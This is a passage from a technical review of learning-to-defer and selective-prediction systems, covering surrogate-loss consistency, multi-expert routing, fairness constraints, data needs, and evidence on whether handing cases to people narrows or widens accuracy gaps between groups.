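A surrogate loss is consistent if the scores that minimise its expected value also produce the ideal decisions. For this loss, the best shares are each answer's true probability and the person's chance of being right, all divided by 1 plus the person's chance of being right. In the two-group example, with two possible answers, they are:

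| | Model's preferred answer | Other answer | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (person right 78%) | 39.3% | 16.9% | 43.8% |
| Group B (person right 62%) | 43.2% | 18.5% | 38.3% |

"Defer" wins in group A and loses in group B, as it should.

Mozannar and Sontag extend the objective of Madras and colleagues to more than two answers and show that this version is not consistent. It compares the model's log loss with the person's error rate, which are on different scales. In group B, a model with a well-calibrated confidence of 70% has an expected log loss of 0.61, while the person's error rate is 0.38. Minimizing the objective therefore sends the case to the person, who is right less often. In an image-recognition test, by contrast, the system never deferred, because the model's loss on its training images fell toward zero while the person's error rate stayed the same.

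Consistency is guaranteed only with unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent the best scores. With a limited model, the developer may have to choose which group it should serve. Mozannar and Sontag describe two groups whose cases no single straight line can classify, and a person who is always right about the majority. A model trained on both groups without regard to the person fits neither. A model trained jointly with the deferral rule can fit the minority and leave the majority to the person. In 200 simulations of a similar set-up, joint training was 6.4 points more accurate on average than training the model separately and then comparing its confidence with the person's. They got this gain only by setting the loss to ignore the true answer wherever the person was right. The standard version of the loss did no better than separate training.

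### Separate training, several people and limited time

Joint training is impossible if a hospital has bought a model it can't change. In two-stage training, which dates from the early 2020s, developers first finalise the model and then train a router to decide whether the model or a person handles each case. This is more practical, but the model can no longer specialise in cases that people find hard.

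Most recent methods also choose among several people. The ideal rule then compares the model with whoever is most likely to be right about the case. *MPD$^2$-Router* (2026), a system for glaucoma screening, also accounts for which readers are available. In its evaluation, the readers' average accuracy looked high for most kinds of case but concealed differences between individual readers.

*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) shows why the 2020 loss works less well as people are added. The model's possible answers and the people all share one total of 100%. If the model's answer has a 70% chance of being right and each of five people has a 78% chance, the best shares are 14.3% for the answer and 15.9% for each person. The order is still correct, but a small estimation error can reverse it. A training case also counts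 six times as much if all five people were right as if none was. If people do badly on group B's cases, those cases therefore count for less in training, although they most need a good model.

Another recent method rewards only the person with the highest score so far among those who were right, which lowers the scores of the others who were right. Montreuil and colleagues show that this can suppress a rare specialist, who might be the only reader with much experience of group B. Their own loss estimates each person's chance of being right separately, with no shared total. It preserved rare specialists in simulations and also allows two-stage training. But their tests used standard benchmarks, such as sets of small images, and did not measure accuracy for groups of people.

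People's time is usually limited, so the system can hand over only some cases. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method. The developer sets a target coverage, which is the share of cases the model must answer itself. The system then ranks cases by how much better a person is likely to do than the model, and hands over only the highest-ranked ones. At 90% coverage, it hands over the top tenth.

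Such a limit can exclude a whole group. Suppose handing over a difficult case raises accuracy by 12 points in group A and 10 in group B. If group A has enough difficult cases to fill the person's day, group B gets no help, even though the ranking makes the best use of the person's time on average.

### Adding explicit fairness constraints

A team that combines a fair model with a fair person can still be unfair. In the next example, half of the deserving loan applicants in each group are salaried and half are self-employed, and the system hands all self-employed applicants to a loan officer.

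| Deserving applicants approved (invented example) | Model | Officer | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, salaried | 80% | 40% | 80% |
| Group A, self-employed | 40% | 80% | 80% |
| Group B, salaried | 40% | 80% | 40% |
| Group B, self-employed | 80% | 40% | 40% |

The model and the officer would each approve 60% of deserving applicants in both groups. The team approves 80% in group A and 40% in group B.

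Charusaie and Samadi (2024), in *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems*, therefore apply the constraint to the team's decisions and choose the model's answers and the deferral rule together. The developer sets a tolerance, such as a gap of at most 2 points, and the method finds the most accurate team within it. The developer can limit the person's workload in the same way.

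Demographic parity requires similar approval rates in both groups. The best rule under this constraint subtracts t from the value of each approval, where t is positive in the group that the team approves more often and negative in the other. The system then takes the option with the highest value. The table shows an applicant from a group where t is −10 points, which adds 10 points to the value of an approval.

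| Option | Value | Without the constraint | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model refuses | P(default) | 54% | 54% |
| Model approves | P(repay) − t | 46% | 56% |
| Officer decides | P(officer right) − t × P(officer approves) | 55% | 55.5% |

Without the constraint, the case goes to the officer, who approves only 5% of such applicants. With it, the model approves the loan, but this decision is right 46% of the time, while the officer's would be right 55% of the time.

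The charge and the credit are inversely proportional to the sizes of their groups. If the group with the credit makes up a tenth of applicants, its 10-point credit comes with a charge of about 1.1 points in the other group.

Charusaie and Samadi also give a rule for equality of opportunity, which compares approval rates only among deserving applicants. Many newer methods have no such constraint. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) acknowledges that its method has none and warns that the pattern of deferrals in a loan system could reveal applicants' demographic traits.

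### What data the system needs

The standard methods need the recorded features, the true outcome and a person's decision for every training case. Fairness penalties and constraints also need each person's group.

Missing outcomes can make the person look more accurate than they are. In the earlier bail example, where the court never learns which detentions were needless, judges appear right in 84% of group A's recorded cases and 90% of group B's. Their true accuracy is 74.4% in group A and 60% in group B. A system trained on the recorded cases would overestimate the judges' accuracy most in group B, and could hand them cases that the model would decide better.

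Some training cases may lack human decisions, because collecting an expert's opinion on every case is expensive. Mozannar and Sontag train a second model on the cases that have human decisions, use it to predict whether the person would have been right in the others, and then train the system on both sets of cases. They tested this with 50,000 photographs without human answers and about 5,000 with them. The human-AI team was right on 96.3% of test images, compared with 95.1% when the classifier and the model of the person were trained separately. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) describes a related method by Nguyen and colleagues, which learns with missing human answers and also controls people's workload.

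Filling gaps this way is risky for a small group. If nearly all the recorded decisions concern group A, the second model may predict that the person is right 78% of the time in group B as well. With 50 recorded decisions from group B, the 95% confidence interval around the person's true accuracy of 62% runs from about 49% to 75%, so the data can't show whether the person or the model, at 70%, is more accurate. Narrowing the interval to 8 points either way takes about 140 group B decisions on cases where the model's confidence is about 70%.

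Once the system is running, people decide only the cases it hands over. Palomba and colleagues show that when the true outcomes are known and the model's answers to the deferred cases are available, an evaluator can compare them directly with the person's. If the model's answers are not available, the evaluator can compare cases just above and just below the deferral threshold, which shows the effect of deferral only near that threshold. Neither comparison shows whether people would have done better on the cases the model kept with high confidence. To find out, an organisation can send people a small random sample of those cases, with extra cases from small groups.

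People's past decisions may also be a poor guide to how they will perform once the system selects their cases. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays, where the rarer class made up 3.2% of the training data. At 90% coverage, the methods handed people between 38% and 48% of the cases in that class.

Pesenti and colleagues then asked 226 people to classify 150 galaxy images each. People whose images came mostly from one class were less accurate on that class than people who saw a more balanced mixture. An exploratory analysis suggests that they expected a more even mixture and began to doubt correct answers. A deferral rule based on decisions about an ordinary mixture of cases could therefore overestimate the person's accuracy on the cases it hands over. The study did not compare demographic groups, but a system that hands over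 mostly one group's cases could also skew the mixture of diagnoses that the person sees.

### How PecMan works without knowing the patient's group

Charusaie and Samadi's rule uses a person's group at the moment of decision, as does a version of Madras and colleagues' method with separate thresholds for each group. A hospital may not have that information, or the law may forbid its use. PecMan, a system for medical images, needs group labels only for training and evaluation. Zhang, Masroor and colleagues (2026), in *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation*, build it in three steps:

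1. They train a shared network that converts images into features. Its loss gives extra weight to difficult images and to groups whose losses differ most from the overall pattern.
2. They freeze that network and add a separate classifier for each group, such as one for men and one for women, trained only on that group's images.
3. They train a gate and a consolidator. The gate looks at the image and gives a weight between 0 and 1 to each classifier and to the clinician. The consolidator combines the weighted answers into a diagnosis.

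The third step limits clinicians' workload by setting a minimum for the average weight on the AI classifiers. In use, the system rounds each weight to 0 or 1, so it either consults or ignores each classifier and clinician. It can consult several at once, which makes it more than a deferral system.

For example, when the system classified a skin image from a woman, the gate gave 0.21 to the men's classifier, 0.85 to the women's and 0.61 to the clinician, so the system used only the last two. The women's classifier predicted "benign", but the clinician said "malignant". The consolidator output "benign", which was correct.

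The gate can misidentify a patient's sex without causing a wrong diagnosis. When half of the skin images were assigned to AI, roughly three in ten of those went to the classifier for the other sex, but Zhang and colleagues report that each classifier also performed adequately on the other group.

The design becomes harder to maintain as the number of groups grows, because each group needs its own classifier and enough labelled images to train it. Zhang and colleagues tested only two groups at a time. They also simulated the clinicians by adding random errors to the correct diagnoses. In three of the four image collections, the simulated clinician was equally likely to be right about every image. The ideal choice between model and clinician then depends only on the model's confidence, so those three tests can't show whether PecMan learns which patients a real clinician diagnoses well. In the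 fourth, a collection of mammograms, the simulated clinician was right 92% of the time for women aged 55 or under and 98% of the time for older women, so the gate had a difference between groups to learn.

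## Does handing cases to people narrow or widen the gaps between groups?

Handing cases to people can narrow or widen the gaps between groups. A team's accuracy on a group depends on how accurate the model is on the cases it keeps, how many it hands over, and how well people decide those. Most studies measure only the model's part or only the people's.

### Withholding doubtful answers

Selective prediction, which withholds a model's low-confidence answers, can widen accuracy gaps between groups, even though the groups with the highest error rates would seem to have the most to gain from it. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues tested this on five datasets in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2021). As the model withheld more answers, average accuracy on the answered cases rose in all five datasets, but accuracy in the worst-served group often did not.

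| Dataset | Task | Worst group's accuracy as the model withheld more |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Hair colour in photographs | Fell |
| Waterbirds | Type of bird | Rose by 10 points at most, and sometimes fell |
| CheXpert-device | Fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays | Rose by 10 points at most, and sometimes fell |
| CivilComments | Toxic online comments | Rose by 10 points at most, and sometimes fell |
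| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | Rose slowly, but stayed below 80% until the model answered very few cases |

The chest X-rays show how this happens. Doctors often treat fluid around the lungs with a chest drain, which is visible on the X-ray, so a model can learn to look for the drain instead of the fluid. It then misses patients who have fluid but no drain yet, who most need a diagnosis. Withholding doubtful answers barely improved accuracy for these patients, because the model was often confident when it was wrong. The researchers had selected the images to strengthen the link between drains and fluid. The groups in these tests are defined by a true answer together with a misleading clue, so they are not necessarily demographic groups.

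Jones and colleagues explain the pattern with the margin of each answer. The margin equals the model's confidence if the answer is right, and minus that confidence if it is wrong. With a threshold t, the model withholds every answer with a margin between −t and t, which gives

accuracy on answered cases = (share with margin above t) ÷ (share above t + share below −t)

Raising t removes right answers as well as wrong ones. The researchers prove that, for many common distributions of margins, including bell curves, a group's accuracy rises steadily with t if the model gets at least half of that group's cases right when it withholds nothing, and falls steadily otherwise.

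In the invented example below, each group's margins follow a bell curve of the same width, and the threshold is one standard deviation from zero.

| Invented example | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right, if it answers every case | 80% | 55% | 40% |
| Share of cases it answers with the threshold | 47% | 32% | 33% |
| Model right on those cases | 93% | 59% | 32% |
| Team right, if people get 80% of the other cases right | 86% | 73% | 64% |

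On the cases the model answers, the gap between groups A and B widens from 25 points to 34. But the team's gap is only 13 points, because the model hands over more of group B's cases and people decide them equally well in both groups. If people were right in 60% of the cases handed over from group B, the team's gap would be 26 points, slightly wider than the model's original gap. Jones and colleagues measured only the answered cases, so their results don't show how the gap would change for a whole team.

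Even skilled people can't correct the model's errors in cases they never see. In the example, the model is confidently wrong in 13% of all group B cases and 3% of all group A cases. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* advises developers to check that the chosen deferral rate doesn't leave many unreliable predictions in use. Developers could check this separately for each group.

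Jones and colleagues had better results when they first trained the model to be about equally accurate across groups. They used group DRO, which minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest loss. Withholding predictions then improved accuracy at roughly the same rate in each group. Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, and the developer has to know in advance which groups matter.

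### Does even withholding mean equal treatment?

Some systems withhold answers at similar rates across groups. In *Knowing When to Defer*, Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) tested three models that predict whether a student will answer the next mathematics question correctly. The data were 149,278 answers from 1,493 students on Eedi, an online learning platform. The researchers ran each model 100 times with random parts switched off, and withheld the fifth of predictions that varied most between runs. Accuracy on the remaining predictions was 2.3 to 3.0 percentage points higher than the 72% measured before any were withheld.

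| Students | Share of predictions withheld |
|---|---|
| Female, male and unspecified gender | 19–22% |
| Four levels of ability | 16–23% |
| School years 5 to 8 | 15–18% |
| School years 9 to 11 | 22–29% |

The researchers think the rate rises with school year because older students get harder questions, and they don't consider this unfair. The explanation is plausible, but comparing younger and older students on equally hard questions would test it better.

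Similar rates of withholding do not guarantee similar accuracy, because a model can withhold a fifth of its answers in each of two groups and still make twice as many errors on the remaining answers in one group as in the other. The weakest students had the fewest predictions withheld (16% to 17%), which Mitton and colleagues take as evidence that the system does not send weak students to teachers by default. It may also mean that some weak students receive confident predictions of failure that no teacher checks, since the study also found that the models tended to predict failure very confidently on hard questions.

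No teachers took part in the study. The published error rates imply that the models were right on about 60% to 63% of the predictions they withheld, so handing those cases to teachers would improve accuracy only if teachers were right more often.

### Do people decide a handed-over case as they would alone?

Researchers often estimate a team's accuracy by combining the model's answers with decisions that people made earlier, when no system was handing them cases. This assumes that people would decide the same way if they knew the AI had declined to answer, but two experiments suggest that they may not.

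In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), Bondi, Koster and colleagues asked 198 online participants whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Each participant judged 80 images that the AI would have handed over, chosen so that the AI was right on half. With some images, participants saw the AI's prediction, a notice that it had deferred, or both.

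Participants were right 58.4% of the time with the image alone and 61.9% when they also saw the notice of deferral. The researchers suggest that the notice made people concentrate harder, but they did not test this. Showing the AI's prediction lowered accuracy by an average of 2.4 points. Compared with the image alone, the prediction without the notice raised accuracy by 5.1 points where the AI was right and lowered it by 8.7 points where the AI was wrong. Participants already agreed with most of the AI's right answers, so seeing the prediction could change more of their answers where the AI was wrong.

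People and the AI also tended to misclassify the same images. When participants did not see the AI's prediction, they were right on 66.3% of the images it classified correctly and 50.5% of those it got wrong, which is no better than guessing. In past records, individual volunteers had been right on about 96% of images in the wider collection, though those were different people and mostly easier images. A developer who used that figure to predict people's accuracy on the deferred images would have greatly overestimated it.

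In *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with 259 clinicians from nine US states. The clinicians read the records of real hospital patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each of three conditions was a cause, namely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). They judged three cases without AI, then six with it. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, saw all the AI's predictions. For the other clinicians, the system withheld the predictions likely to mislead and displayed "the model defers to you" instead.

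The researchers picked those predictions by hand. There were 28 of them, out of 135, and the AI was right on only about 10%. The experiment therefore tests how clinicians respond to a very good deferral rule, not whether a developer could build one. These are the results for the 28 diagnoses:

| | Right | False positives, among patients without the condition | Missed diagnoses, among patients with it |
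|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 66% | 27% | 39% |
| Clinicians who saw the AI's mostly wrong predictions | 56% | 43% | 44% |
| Clinicians told that the AI deferred | 64% | 21% | 46% |

Withholding the predictions almost restored accuracy, but the clinicians made different mistakes than they did alone. They overdiagnosed less often and missed more diagnoses. The increase in missed diagnoses could be due to chance, but the same pattern appeared in treatment, where clinicians missed 35% more of the treatments that patients needed, and that increase was statistically significant.

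Clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction to mean that the condition was absent, although they had to correctly answer a question about this before continuing. They still saw the AI's predictions for the patient's other possible conditions, which may have drawn their attention away from the condition with no prediction. Jabbour and colleagues could not distinguish between these explanations.

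Neither experiment compared groups of patients, but the clinicians' shift toward missed diagnoses could affect groups differently even if clinicians treated everyone the same way. If p is the share of handed-over patients who have the condition, the table implies that

change in errors, compared with clinicians alone = 7p − 6(1 − p) percentage points

In a group where 30% of these patients have the condition, errors fall by about 2 points. Where 70% have it, errors rise by about 3 points, and the additional errors are missed diagnoses. A system that hands over cases more often for one group would also expose that group more often to the change in clinicians' behaviour. The differences used in this formula are imprecise, so the calculation illustrates a risk rather than estimating its size.

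### PecMan's results on the FairHAI benchmark

Zhang and colleagues tested PecMan, their system with a separate classifier for each group, on a benchmark they call FairHAI. It covers four public collections of medical images and compares two groups in each:

- HAM10000 has 9,948 skin images, divided by sex.
- CMMD has 5,152 mammograms, divided at age 55.
- CheXpert has about 223,000 chest X-rays, divided by sex.
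- MIMIC-CXR has about 371,000 chest X-rays, divided into white and non-white patients.

The benchmark measures AUROC at every level of coverage (the share of cases the AI decides), from 0 to 100%, and averages the results. A second score subtracts a penalty for differences between the groups. PecMan scored highest on both measures in every collection. The table compares it with the fairness-penalised method of Madras and colleagues, with both scores on a scale of 0 to 100.

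| | PecMan: score | PecMan: penalty for group differences | Madras and colleagues: score | Madras and colleagues: penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 (sex) | 97.6 | 0.4 | 94.0 | 0.4 |
| CMMD (age) | 92.9 | 3.2 | 92.0 | 3.4 |
| MIMIC-CXR (race) | 93.0 | 0.8 | 91.0 | 0.1 |

On CheXpert, PecMan scored 93.5 after the penalty and Madras and colleagues' method 91.5.

PecMan was more accurate, but these figures give little evidence that it narrowed the gaps between groups. Its penalty was about the same as the older method's on the skin images and mammograms, and larger on the X-rays divided by race. It still had the higher penalised score on the X-rays because its better overall performance outweighed what looks like a wider racial gap. At least one published figure must be wrong, since an ordinary classifier's CheXpert score is higher after the penalty (91.6) than before it (91.2).

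Zhang and colleagues simulated the clinicians, assuming they err slightly less often than the AI. The simulated clinicians were right 98% of the time on skin images and 95% on both sets of chest X-rays. They behaved the same when the system handed them a case, whereas real people might become more careful or start missing diagnoses. The largest penalties appeared on the mammograms, where the researchers had set the simulated clinician to be 6 points less accurate for younger women. This gap may have carried over into the team's results, although the images could also have been harder for one age group.

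### Comparing cases on either side of the threshold

Palomba and colleagues treat deferral as an intervention and ask how much it changes accuracy. When the model's answers to the deferred cases are available, the gain on those cases is the person's accuracy minus the model's. The team's overall gain is that difference multiplied by the share of cases deferred. A 20-point gain on a tenth of cases adds only 2 points overall, so a small overall change can hide a large effect on the people whose cases are deferred.

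Palomba and colleagues calculated the gain from deferral separately for men and women on a set of about 4,400 chest X-rays, a fifth of which they kept for testing. For men, the gain reached 26 points when the system handed over a fifth of cases. For women, it was smaller and never statistically significant. They conclude that deferral benefited men but not women.

That conclusion is too strong without a test of the difference between the two gains. At that level of deferral, the system handed over only about 176 test images. If half came from women, and only one of the person and the model was right on 40% of those, the 95% confidence interval for the gain among women would be about ±13 points. The human answers were also stored labels drawn at random from several experts' readings, and nobody had told those experts that a system was handing them the case.

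An outside auditor may not get the model's answers for cases handed to people. When those answers are missing, Palomba and colleagues use regression discontinuity, which compares cases just above and just below the deferral threshold. These cases have nearly the same score for how much better a person is likely to do than the model, but people decide those above the threshold and the model decides those below. If people are right in 78% of the cases just above it and the model is right in 70% of those just below, handing over a case at the threshold raises accuracy by 8 percentage points.

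This estimate can help decide whether to move the threshold. A positive gain is a reason to hand over more cases, and a negative gain is a reason to hand over fewer. At the best threshold the gain is close to zero, because the person and the model do about equally well on cases at that threshold. Deferral can still be useful when the gain is zero, because people may be much better than the model on the cases with the highest scores. If the gain is positive for one group and negative for another, a single threshold hands over too few of the first group's cases and too many of the second's.

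A small group rarely has enough cases near the threshold for an evaluator to find this out. Suppose a system has decided 10,000 cases, and 1,000 of them are close enough to the threshold to compare, half on each side. A group that makes up a tenth of all cases would have about 50 on each side. By the standard formula, detecting a rise from 70% to 78% takes about 470 cases on each side, and with 50 the rise would have to be about 21 points. Including cases further from the threshold makes the samples larger, but those cases are less alike. A large group can have the same problem if most of its scores are far from the threshold. In Palomba and colleagues' tests on real data, many of the estimates at the threshold were not statistically significant even with all groups combined.

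The method also assumes that the accuracy of both the person and the model would change smoothly across the threshold if nothing else changed there. Palomba and colleagues warn that this assumption could fail if people put more effort into cases they know the system has deferred, as Bondi and colleagues' participants may have done. The method further assumes that handing over one case doesn't affect the decision in another. Raji and Liu (2025) argue in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* that human behaviour often violates this second assumption. A radiologist who receives 40 difficult scans in a day may decide the last ones less carefully, so the effect of handing over one scan can depend on how many came before it.

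### When a metric counts deferral as correct

Standard accuracy gives a model no credit for recognising that it might be wrong. *Deference-Aware Evaluation for Human-in-the-Loop AI Systems* (2026) proposes counting an appropriate deferral as a correct answer, so that only confident wrong answers are failures. ("Deference" in the title means what is called deferral here.)

The paper applies the idea to 2,729 studies that six AI models screened for inclusion in systematic reviews. The model that ranked first on the usual measure, the share of relevant studies it found, was among the weakest on the new one. It found so many by confidently including studies that did not belong, and it almost never deferred. The best-calibrated model ranked first on the new measures at every confidence threshold. The new measures are useful for choosing a model because an organisation can catch a doubtful answer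 more easily than a confident mistake.

The metric becomes misleading when an evaluator uses it to judge the whole team. If every deferral counts as correct,

metric − team's accuracy = (share of cases handed over) × (people's error rate on those cases)

The difference is negligible when people are almost always right. But when they are less accurate for one group, the metric overstates the team's performance most in that group, as in this invented example.

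| Invented example, 100 cases per group | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers, and is right | 66 | 66 |
| Model answers, and is wrong | 4 | 4 |
| Model hands over | 30 | 30 |
| People right on the handed-over cases | 27 | 15 |
| Score if every deferral counts as correct | 96% | 96% |
| Team's actual accuracy | 93% | 81% |

Suppose the model would have been right on 18 of the 30 handed-over cases in each group, giving it an overall accuracy of 84% alone in both. Deferral raises accuracy by 9 points in group A and lowers it by 3 in group B, creating a 12-point gap, but the metric is the same for both groups. A developer could raise group B's score on this metric to 100% by handing over every case, even if people continued to get half of the additional cases wrong.

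An evaluator can correct this by scoring each deferral as people's measured accuracy on the cases deferred from the same group. In the example, a deferral would earn 0.9 in group A and 0.5 in group B, so the overall score would match the team's actual accuracy.

Measuring people's accuracy requires correct answers that don't come from the same people. Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines*, study organisations where the people who receive deferred cases also supply the training labels. If those people share a bias against group B, their decisions will agree with the labels and appear accurate. Keswani et al. propose matching cases to people using whatever is already known, even roughly, about who is likely to judge which cases well. That could help group B if at least some of the available people judge its cases well, but it requires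 some knowledge of their strengths that doesn't come from the biased labels.
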